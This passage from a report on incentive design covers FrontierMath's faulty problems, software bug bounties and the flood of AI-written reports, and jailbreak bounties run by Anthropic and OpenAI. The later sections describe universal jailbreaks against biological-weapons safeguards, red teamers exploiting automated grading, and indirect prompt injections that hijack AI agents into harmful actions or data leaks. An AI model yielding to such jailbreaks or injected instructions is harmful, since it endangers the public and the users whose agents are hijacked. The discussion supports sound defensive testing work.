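Tier 4 has the hardest problems but did not have the highest share of faults. The five-point gap could easily be chance, since the tier has only 50 problems. Epoch AI removed a clearly larger share of the faulty problems in Tier 4 (7 of 19) than in the other tiers (5 of 128). A research-level problem may depend on a single argument, leaving little to repair if that argument fails.

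Epoch AI's earlier estimates were far lower. At release, it estimated that 7 percent of problems were faulty. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and used 10 percent as a cautious estimate.

The low estimate affected how Epoch AI interpreted the models' failures. Various models had together solved 165 of the 290 problems (57 percent), and Epoch AI guessed that this share would level off below 70 percent with further runs. After allowing 10 percent for errors, it concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably too hard for those models. But 43 percent of the problems in those tiers were faulty, so errors could account for all of that 20 percent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar.

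### Why human reviewers missed so much

Epoch AI called the faults "small but critical". It had earlier named three kinds of error: fatal ambiguities in the wording, wrong reference answers, and faults in the marking programs. Even a small slip can ruin such a problem, because the program checks for an exact match with the reference answer and gives no credit for a sound method.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records some errors from January 2026. In one case, a faulty marking program had rejected correct answers to a Tier 4 problem from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. In another, a problem in the public sample was worded incorrectly, and several models had correctly answered the question as written. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the buyer has a cheap warning that the problem or its marking may be wrong.

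By 11 May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid and began a thorough human review. The final figure of 42 percent was higher, which suggests that the human review found errors the AI-assisted review had missed.

Cost probably explains much of what the original reviewers missed. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve and the hardest take days. At $100 an hour, an independent solution costs $600 if it takes six hours and $2,400 if it takes three eight-hour days. Solving the hardest problems again could therefore cost more than buying them. Reading the author's solution is cheaper, but the reader tends to follow the author's reasoning and may accept the same unstated assumption.

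A capable model can attempt each problem independently, and people can then examine the disagreements. This works much better once models can solve most of the problems, because fewer of the disagreements come from the model's mistakes. The best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 scored 29 percent in October 2025, while Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected problems in June 2026.

### What the errors say about the fees

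FrontierMath shows that generous fees and review by fellow experts do not guarantee correct items. It doesn't show that the tiered fee caused the errors, because Epoch AI did not commission a similar set for a flat fee or an hourly wage. The difficulty of the mathematics and the apparent lack of a separate fee for reviewing could explain the errors equally well. Humanity's Last Exam, which used a prize pool, also had many faulty answers, but its auditors used different methods from FrontierMath's, so comparing the error rates can't show which form of payment is better.

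Epoch AI could use its own records to compare $300 questions with $1,000 questions, which its published figures for Tiers 1 to 3 combine. If the same authors made more mistakes in their higher-paid questions than in their lower-paid ones, even when the solutions were equally long, that would be some evidence against raising fees steeply between tiers.

Epoch AI repaired 135 of the 147 faulty problems, so little of the money was wasted. A buyer in this position probably gains more from spending on checks than from raising the top fee. The buyer could also hold back the extra payment for a higher tier until someone has solved the problem independently.

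Paying more for harder problems may also buy an advantage that soon disappears. GPT-5 Pro once held the Tier 4 record with 13 percent, on problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38 percent on Tier 4 and 50 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, so Tier 4 was still harder for it. On the corrected version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on Tier 4 and 87 percent on the lower tiers, so Tier 4 was no longer harder for this model, though it may still be harder for people.

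### What contributors knew about the buyer

The price a writer will accept depends partly on who gets the work. A mathematician might write a problem for $300 to help an independent institute measure AI, but ask for more, or refuse, if an AI company will own it. Many FrontierMath contributors lacked the information to make that choice. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50.

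Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only later, ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

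The job advertisement told authors to keep their questions off services such as Slack and Google Drive so that the questions would not end up in a model's training data. An author who followed this instruction could reasonably have assumed that no AI developer would see the answers.

The results give no clear sign that OpenAI's access improved its scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42 percent of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI had kept back. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the 20 held back. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the held-back groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit from access.

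Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and its invitation to the Tier 4 symposium disclosed both. A buyer can avoid the same dispute with a contract that names the funder, the owner and everyone who will be able to see the answers.

### Open problems and their verifiers

Epoch AI's newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI selected them. Writers can't get a reference answer wrong because there isn't one. Instead, the contributor supplies a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem was to find a polynomial whose Galois group, which describes the symmetries among its roots, is the group M23. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial qualifies, but no known method could find one.

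Epoch AI's call for contributors offered a paid contract for a package containing an account of a mathematical problem's history and importance, a precise statement of the task, and a verifier with test cases. The fee depends on how much work the package takes, which usually depends on how complex the verifier is. Contributors therefore gain little by exaggerating how hard the mathematics is. They could make the verifier needlessly complicated, but another programmer can check for that by reading the code.

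In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, three mathematicians on an editorial board place each problem in one of four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", according to how significant a solution would be. Even a problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Past attempts are useful evidence of difficulty because a contributor can't easily fake them. When several tiers seem plausible, the board leans towards the lower one.

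Mistakes now occur mainly in the verifier or in the choice of problem. Epoch AI tests each verifier on related problems with known solutions and reviews the code. Even so, when it expanded the collection to 50 problems in July 2026, it removed two because their verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, and another because it no longer considered the problem important enough. In September it removed one more because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check.

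Epoch AI estimates that at least 10 percent of the open problems, and probably less than 40 percent, have no solution that a verifier could confirm. These would make a percentage score misleading, so Epoch AI records which problems AI has solved and leaves the rest open. It retires each problem once somebody solves it, so the buyer must keep commissioning new ones. The format also limits coverage because it favours problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, especially in combinatorics and number theory.

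Contributors can gain academic credit as well as a fee. The two people who obtained the first AI solution from GPT-5.4 Pro could become co-authors with the problem's contributor on any resulting paper, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI owns this collection, sells anyone access to the verifiers, and uses the proceeds to help pay the mathematicians. OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

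For some problems, a general proof checker can replace the custom verifier. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 open problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so the buyer still needs to pay an expert to compare the two.

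## What software bug bounties show about rewards

A security engineer can often check a report of a software flaw by repeating the attack, just as a verifier can check a proposed solution to an open problem. Software firms have bought such reports from strangers, known as *bug hunters*, for decades, and researchers have measured what the firms received for what they paid. The two largest platforms that connect firms with bug hunters host about 3,300 bounty programmes, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023).

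### The rules of a programme

Every programme has a *scope*, a list of the products and kinds of flaw it pays for. The code-hosting site GitHub also publishes a list of findings that don't qualify. GitHub's *Raising the bar* explains that the company generally won't pay for an attack that works only because a user chose to trust malicious content, such as a file with hidden instructions that the user gives to an AI tool. Scope largely determines where hunters look, because they have little reason to search where they can't earn anything.

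GitHub's public bug bounty programme sets rewards by severity, paying $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. GitHub's own staff decide the severity, and hunters have a reason to argue for a higher rating.

Only the first person to report a flaw gets the reward. This prevents friends from sharing a discovery and each being paid for it, and it makes easy flaws less attractive. If four hunters find the same flaw, the reward is $2,000 and each is equally likely to be first, the flaw is worth an average of $500 to each of them, while a flaw that only one of them could have found is worth the full amount. The rule therefore encourages hunters to look for flaws that others would miss, but three of the four hunters who found the same flaw go unpaid, and the firm has to read all four reports.

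A public programme takes reports from anyone, while a private one takes them only from people the firm invites. Many firms start with one kind and add the other.

### What a larger reward buys

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, an average of $1,158 each. Mozilla spent $570,000 on 190 bounties for Firefox, at a flat rate of $3,000. Bounty hunters found 28 percent of the flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories over that period and 24 percent of those in Firefox's.

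Each programme therefore cost about $190,000 a year in rewards, roughly what a firm might spend on one well-paid engineer with overheads. SecurityWeek reported that bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts to find flaws. These figures leave out the hours staff spent reading reports, which matter more now than in 2013. The study is mainly about how many flaws were found. Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome, but Finifter and colleagues attribute this to the browsers' design.

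*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used data from HackerOne, one of the large platforms, to estimate how much higher rewards increase the supply of valid bug reports. The *elasticity* of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of valid reports divided by the percentage change in the reward, was between 0.1 and 0.2. A firm that doubled its rewards could therefore expect only about 10 to 20 percent more valid reports. Many hunters seem to have motives besides money, as did the red teamers interviewed by Inie and colleagues.

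That estimate concerns the number of reports, and the number of severe flaws reported may respond differently to rewards. Google provided a good test in July 2024, when it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the months before the increase with the six months after it, counting each underlying flaw once, however many people reported it. In this table, "high merit" is a label Google's reviewers give to exceptionally good reports.

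| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but high-merit reports tripled. Flaws found in the most sensitive products rose from roughly one every three months to a little over three a month. The estimated elasticity for these flaws is 7.24, but the interval is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, because there were so few of them before the change. The share of flaws in the third of the four product tiers fell by about half, so some hunters probably moved their effort to more sensitive products.

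A low elasticity makes extra flaws expensive, because the firm also pays the new rate for flaws it would have received anyway. The cost of each additional flaw is

new average reward + old average reward / elasticity.

For all flaws, this is $4,175 + $1,507 / 0.206, or about $11,500, nearly three times the new average reward. For high-merit flaws, it is $13,017 + $5,064 / 1.34, or about $16,800, only 1.3 times the new average. A buyer who can recognise the best reports should therefore spend most of any increase on those and leave the other rewards unchanged, as Google did with its lowest tier.

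The study has no randomly chosen comparison group. Two other Google programmes that kept their posted rewards showed no significant change in severe flaws, which supports the view that the higher rewards caused the increase. But a test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found a significant one only for the most sensitive products, not for the total. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October. When Wang and colleagues excluded all cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in high-merit and top-tier flaws remained. The severity result is therefore more convincing than the quantity result.

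The number of newcomers per month hardly changed after the increase, but a few of them were unusually productive. Hunters who already knew Google's products found a larger share of the top-tier and high-merit flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of hunter. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make the paperwork worthwhile. Professionals compare what different firms pay and move to those that pay more.

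### Why the number of hunters matters

Even if a few professionals find most of the severe flaws, a firm has a reason not to deal only with them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) analysed bounty programmes and found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls faster than the reward for it rises.

Suppose a hunter has a 40 percent chance of finding a first flaw worth $500, a 10 percent chance of also finding a second worth $700, and a 2 percent chance of a third worth $1,000. On average, the first is worth $200, the second $70 and the third $20. After the first find, the hunter would do better to try another firm's product, and the firm would benefit more from attracting someone with different habits and tools. The paper also found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. It recommends that firms encourage people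 to move between programmes and point them to large recent changes in the code, where nobody has yet found the easy flaws.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) provides more direct evidence on variety, from Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. External hunters found significantly different kinds of flaw from those that internal teams found, so a bounty added discoveries that more staff of the same kind might have missed. But the flaws that hunters reported also differed from those that real attackers used. Paying by severity can therefore reward flaws that look serious to an engineer but that attackers would not use.

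The same study measured how hard a flaw is to find by the chance that a second person finds it. Duplicate reports are therefore worth recording even if the firm doesn't pay for them. An attacker would probably also find a flaw that five hunters report in a month, so the firm should fix it first.

### The flood of AI-generated reports

All of these studies used data from before 2025, when a hunter still had to put some work into a report. A language model can now write a detailed and plausible report in seconds, whether or not the flaw exists, but the firm still needs an engineer to check whether the flaw is real.

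The best figures come from curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its bug reports for years. The curl bounty opened in 2019 and paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and nearly $5,000 for a high one. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* gives an early count of 477 reports, of which 73, or about 15 percent, described real vulnerabilities.

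Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by July 2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. About 20 percent were obvious "AI slop", and he suspected AI in many of the others. At two reports a week, the team had to read about ten weeks of reports to find one real flaw.

An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid curl's bug bounty rewards and gave the project a further 20 percent of each one. But running the program took up a small team's time and tried its patience, and curl ended it on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

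Stenberg thought the money explained much of the junk, but the evidence for that is mixed. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the volume of reports they received had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Rewards alone therefore can't explain why curl fared so much worse. Curl is one of the best-known programs of its kind, which may have made it an obvious target for people trying out a new tool.

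Reports dropped sharply in February, when curl also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and volume climbed to about twice the 2025 rate. The reports were better this time. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, puts the confirmed share back at 15 to 16 percent, with signs of AI assistance in nearly every report.

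| Period | Rewards | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Real flaws per week |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 to the early count | Yes | 1.4 | 15% | 0.2 |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Spring 2026 | No | 7 or more | 15 to 16% | 1 or more |

AI tools were getting much better when curl stopped paying for reports, which probably explains most of the rise in quality. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox, which has long paid bounties, told Stenberg of the same trend. Still, curl can get about ten times as many reports of real flaws without paying as it got with payment a year earlier, at least while so many people are keen to use AI models to find flaws in famous software.

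Valid reports can overwhelm a team as well. Each needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced the fault, and a public advisory. By May 2026 Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on them. Most of the flaws were minor, and some required combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and has kept the private channel for the rest. Stenberg says more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years belonged in the public group. The change gives attackers a little longer to exploit those flaws, which curl accepted because it could not keep up otherwise.

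Google also cut back in 2026. It temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source reward programme and began to restructure other rewards around complex memory-safety flaws, SecurityWeek reports. These are faults in how a program handles its memory, and they can let an attacker run code.

### Making the sender bear some of the cost

The economics of a bad report are simple. If p is the chance that a report is valid, R is the reward, D is a deposit that the sender loses if it is invalid, and c is the cost of preparing it, the sender gains on average

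pR − (1 − p)D − c.

Preparing a report used to take days, so c was high and people mostly sent reports they believed in. With c close to zero and no deposit, a report is worth sending if it has any chance of success. A 1 percent chance at GitHub's $10,000 reward for a critical flaw is worth $100, which is good pay for a few minutes' work. Reporters also have a reason to call every flaw critical, and LWN, a news site for open-source developers, quotes Stenberg complaining that every report carries that label.

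A deposit can restore the balance, but it has to grow with the reward. If we ignore c, the smallest deposit that deters someone whose chance of success is p is pR / (1 − p). To deter people with less than a 1 percent chance, a firm needs a deposit of about $20 for a $2,000 reward and $101 for a $10,000 reward. Deterring everyone below 10 percent takes deposits of $222 and $1,111. Few students, or researchers in poorer countries, could risk the larger sums, even with a real bug to report.

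People have often urged curl to charge a small fee to submit a report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He tried other measures first. According to LWN, a form that required people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

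GitHub raised c instead. It now treats a report as incomplete unless it includes a working demonstration of the attack and its effect. Hunters may use AI freely if they check the results. Reporting something on the published list of exclusions can damage the sender's standing on HackerOne. A valid suggestion that leads to a fix but reveals no significant risk earns GitHub merchandise instead of cash.

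In July 2026 GitHub went further and split the programme in two, with these rates in GitHub (2026):

| Severity | Public programme | Invited programme | Valid findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. New hunters whose HackerOne record is below a set threshold can submit up to four reports while they build up their record.

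The limit works like a deposit but requires no money. Someone with a 1 percent chance of success per report has about a 4 percent chance of at least one success in four attempts, while someone with a 50 percent chance per report has a 94 percent chance. The limit depends on HackerOne preventing people from opening new accounts, which is how people got around curl's bans.

Under GitHub's invitation rules, a researcher can qualify for rewards three or four times higher with either seven low-severity findings, which earn a total of $1,750 in the public programme, or one critical finding, which earns $10,000. Collecting small flaws may be the easiest way for many people to qualify, although GitHub says it wants fewer and better reports. Requiring at least one finding of medium severity would reduce this problem.

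The split may also reduce the variety of researchers who take part. Google's increase seems to have attracted professionals who were new to its products. At GitHub, such a newcomer would earn $10,000 for a first critical flaw and might choose a firm that pays newcomers more. GitHub's announcements don't include the share of valid reports before or after the changes, so it is too early to tell whether the benefit outweighs any loss of variety.

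### OpenAI's increase of November 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, has raised its rewards since its security bounty opened in 2023 with a maximum of $20,000. In March 2025 it raised the maximum for exceptional critical findings to $100,000, and in November 2026 it raised the rates for ordinary findings as well. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses.

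These rewards are for security flaws in OpenAI's software, such as a way to read another customer's data. The company multiplies the basic reward for very good reports, especially those with a reliable demonstration that isolates the fault and helps engineers fix it. This resembles Google's high-merit label, and Google received about three times as many high-merit reports after it raised its rewards. A five-tier loyalty scheme adds larger bonuses for hunters in the higher tiers. With all bonuses, a hunter can earn $172,000 for an exceptional finding.

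Loyalty payments encourage people to stay, but each person's chance of finding another flaw in the same product falls quickly. OpenAI's short campaigns may offset this. Each has its own pool of bonuses for people who test a newly launched feature, which gives experienced hunters new code to search when they might otherwise leave. Earlier, in 2025, the company offered a narrower set of bonuses, until 30 April, for flaws in access control (the rules on who may see or change what), according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*.

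A bounty campaign works like paying more for questions that fill an empty cell in a grid of test questions. One advantage is that the firm knows exactly when the gap appears, because it launches the feature itself. The deadline also matters, because a permanent bonus for new features would soon cover most of the product and give hunters no reason to look at any feature early, when fewer customers have been exposed to its faults.

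OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still waiting for a decision and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. This is sensible for any buyer who expects to raise prices again, because hunters who think they might miss an increase have a reason to delay reporting a serious flaw, and someone else may exploit it in the meantime.

OpenAI's engineers also use its own models to find and reproduce flaws. If those models find most of the simple flaws, the bounty will increasingly pay for the ones they miss, and a high price per finding could be reasonable even if there are fewer findings.

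### From software to models

OpenAI excluded faults in its models' behaviour from the 2023 programme because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI's later *Safety bug bounty* still excludes general jailbreaks, which the company handles in separate private campaigns. But it may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if a specific step would fix them.

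The first difficulty is reproducing the fault. A software attack under the same conditions usually works every time or not at all, whereas a model may misbehave in only some of its replies to the same input. If a fault appears in 20 percent of replies, an engineer who tries the input five times has a 33 percent chance of seeing nothing and rejecting a valid report. Bringing that risk below 5 percent takes 14 attempts, or 299 if the fault appears in only 1 percent of replies. The rules therefore need to state the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the success rate that earns a reward, so that hunters and staff don't argue over whether a result was due to chance.

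The first-reporter rule is even harder to apply to models. Google treats two reports as duplicates if they stem from the same underlying problem, which an engineer can often locate in the code. A problem in a model usually can't be traced to a particular line. Testing whether a single fix stops both reported attacks also helps less than it would with software, because retraining a model can change its response to thousands of unrelated inputs. The buyer therefore has to compare the methods of attack, as when measuring coverage, and should expect disputes.

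Fixes are also less final for AI models than for ordinary software. Once a firm has patched a flaw in its code, the next hunter must find a different one, and the product gradually becomes harder to attack. A model trained to refuse one input may still fail on a slight rewording of it, so the developer could keep paying for variants without making the model much safer. Paying more for an attack method that works on many different requests, and little for a single bad reply, reduces that risk.

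The findings on the work of reading reports and on who responds to higher pay depend less on what is being reported. People can produce doubtful reports about a model as easily as doubtful reports about code, and checking them may take longer because it requires repeated attempts. Limiting first submissions and requiring a demonstration should therefore be at least as useful as they are for software. Google's experience also suggests that a large reward for the most serious faults can draw skilled people away from lesser ones, if the developer can say in advance which faults are the most serious.

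## Bounties and contests for jailbreaks

A developer who wants to pay most for the most serious faults in a model must first specify those faults. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen universal jailbreaks, mainly on biological and chemical weapons, and offer tens of thousands of dollars for one. Contest organisers usually set easier targets and divide the prize money among many more successful attempts.

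By August 2024, Anthropic already ran an invitation-only programme that paid outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that month that no technology company had a formal process for this. Anthropic's expansion of the programme added a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. The table lists the main offers since then, including those in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

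| Offer | Target | Highest advertised reward | Entry |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Ten forbidden questions | $15,000 | By invitation |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Eight questions in a public demonstration | $20,000 | Anyone |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 | By invitation |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 | Vetted applicants |
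| Anthropic, by January 2026 | Eight questions | $35,000 | By invitation |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Five questions with one prompt | $25,000 | Vetted applicants |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak of a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |

### What counts as success

Rewarding universal jailbreaks avoids paying for every rewording of a single attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that universal jailbreaks are also the most dangerous kind, because an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed help at nearly every step. At the rate the paper takes from its most successful red teamer, an attacker would have a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers throughout a ten-step process is 0.6 percent.

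Their paper reports the results of the bounty that Anthropic announced in August 2024. A program graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half as many points as that model's average answer. The results depended heavily on this threshold. Of 113 reports, nine had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions by this standard, but none had more than five when answers had to match the unguarded model's detail.

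Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best reports mostly exploited the grading and did little to defeat the safeguards. The answers they elicited earned enough points to pass, but many were much less useful than an unguarded model's. A bonus for fooling a model fails in a similar way, because people submit whatever earns the bonus. A developer can reduce this problem by having a specialist read the answers before it pays a large reward.

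OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions from a clean chat without triggering the company's moderation system. This rule is simple to check, but it excludes methods that need a small adjustment for each question, even though a criminal could easily make those adjustments.

Anthropic had to judge whether jailbreaks were universal after its public demonstration in February 2025, when four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one of the four methods as universal and another as borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two did not qualify. The rules should therefore state how much of a prompt may change from one question to the next.

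They should also say whether the whole product is in scope, since an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of it. One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had deployed the safeguards and did not count it against the safeguards themselves.

### All or nothing, or partial awards

In September 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that cleared all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. It might also make smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion. Red teamers can't plan around a discretionary award because they don't know what it is worth.

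A published partial award can change whether a red teamer takes part. Suppose a red teamer expects to spend 40 hours and has a 2 percent chance of clearing all ten questions and a 20 percent chance of clearing exactly six. If only full success pays, a $25,000 reward is worth $500 on average, or $12.50 an hour. Adding a fixed $5,000 award for clearing six questions would raise the average to $37.50 an hour.

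Anthropic scaled its payments to the number of questions answered. It paid $95,000 in its first bounty, including almost $3,000 to participants who answered surveys about their hours. The rest comes to about $20 an hour for an estimated 4,720 hours, or $12 to $28 an hour across the range of plausible estimates. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic would have paid nothing under an all-or-nothing rule, but red teamers might then have worked far fewer hours.

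Partial awards can also encourage people to stop early. Sharma and colleagues note that red teamers got paid once an answer reached half the unguarded model's detail, and that they might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and cut it for attacks that answered fewer questions. Anthropic also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75 percent of the unguarded model's detail. If these multipliers compound, five such answers add about 28 percent to the reward.

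Paying for partial success gives red teamers some income and a reason to continue. When Anthropic introduced its new rewards, it also replaced half of the questions and gave red teamers more guidance, so its results can't show how much the rewards contributed.

### First finder or every finder

OpenAI's offers of September 2025 and April 2026 reserved the main reward for the first universal jailbreak. Once somebody has won it, the others have little reason to continue, and the developer may learn of only one jailbreak. Secrecy about whether the reward is still available weakens the incentive further, because a 50 percent chance that someone has already won halves the reward's expected value. When OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward, its announcement no longer mentioned the first finder.

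In 2024, Anthropic offered a reward for each novel jailbreak, so several people could win. This suits a developer who wants to know how many different weaknesses a model has, though disputes over duplicates are likely.

For the public demonstration, Anthropic promised $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes. Anthropic also paid the two other entrants who had cleared every question, bringing the total to $55,000. Because the extra $25,000 was unexpected, it could not have motivated anyone during the demonstration, though it may have won goodwill for later programmes.

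### Who may enter and what they may say

About 800 people applied to Anthropic's first bounty. The company invited 405, and an estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the safeguards blocked them at least three times. Reporting only the number of invitations can therefore make a test look more than twice as large as it was.

Anthropic said it restricted entry to give timely feedback. Selecting people by experience can exclude talented beginners, though Anthropic's group included some newcomers. Free access to a model can also attract people who have no interest in testing it. Anthropic first gave red teamers general credits, but later gave them access only to the test system to prevent misuse. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused by the safeguards.

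OpenAI's biology bounties require a non-disclosure agreement that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret. But Inie and colleagues found that red teamers value credit and shared methods, so a blanket agreement removes part of their reward, and the developer may have to pay more to compensate. Anthropic published its winners' names, prizes and total hours after the public demonstration, and the agreement for a private bounty could allow the same disclosures.

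### How often an attack must work

OpenAI also runs a general safety bounty, announced on 25 March 2026. Among other things, OpenAI (2026) pays for attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The attack must make the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and it must work at least 50 percent of the time.

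Chance can still decide borderline cases. If OpenAI tried each attack ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50 percent would pass 62 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 30 percent would pass 15 percent of the time.

Many real attacks work only some of the time. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public contests on its Arena website. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many successful attacks from one of these contests failed when rerun on the same models.

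An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous. If 1,000 agents read a page containing an attack that works one time in ten, about 100 of them would be hijacked. A developer could pay the full reward for attacks that work more than 50 percent of the time and a smaller one for those that work at least 5 percent of the time, instead of using a single cut-off.

### When nobody claims the reward

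An unclaimed bounty shows that the people who tried did not find a qualifying attack in the time they spent. Without a record of how many people tried and for how long, it is weak evidence of safety, because the reward might have drawn five people for an evening or 200 for a month. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement doesn't report how many people took part in the earlier biology bounties, for how long, or whether anyone won. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, or simply to attract better red teamers.

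With a count of hours, a developer can work out roughly what the failure to find an attack rules out. If red teamers find attacks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in H hours is

e^(−rH).

This falls to 5 percent when rH is about 3, so after H hours without success, the true rate is unlikely to be higher than one successful attack per H/3 hours. For the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first bounty, the upper limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The company's newest safeguards withstood 1,736 hours, so their limit is about one per 580 hours. At $100 an hour, 580 hours of work would cost $58,000, which a well-funded attacker could afford. A very skilled attacker might need much less time than the average red teamer.

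Cunningham and colleagues report later tests of four versions of the safeguards. They call an attack high-risk if it answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gives.

| Safeguards | Queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older version | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| First replacement | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
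| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
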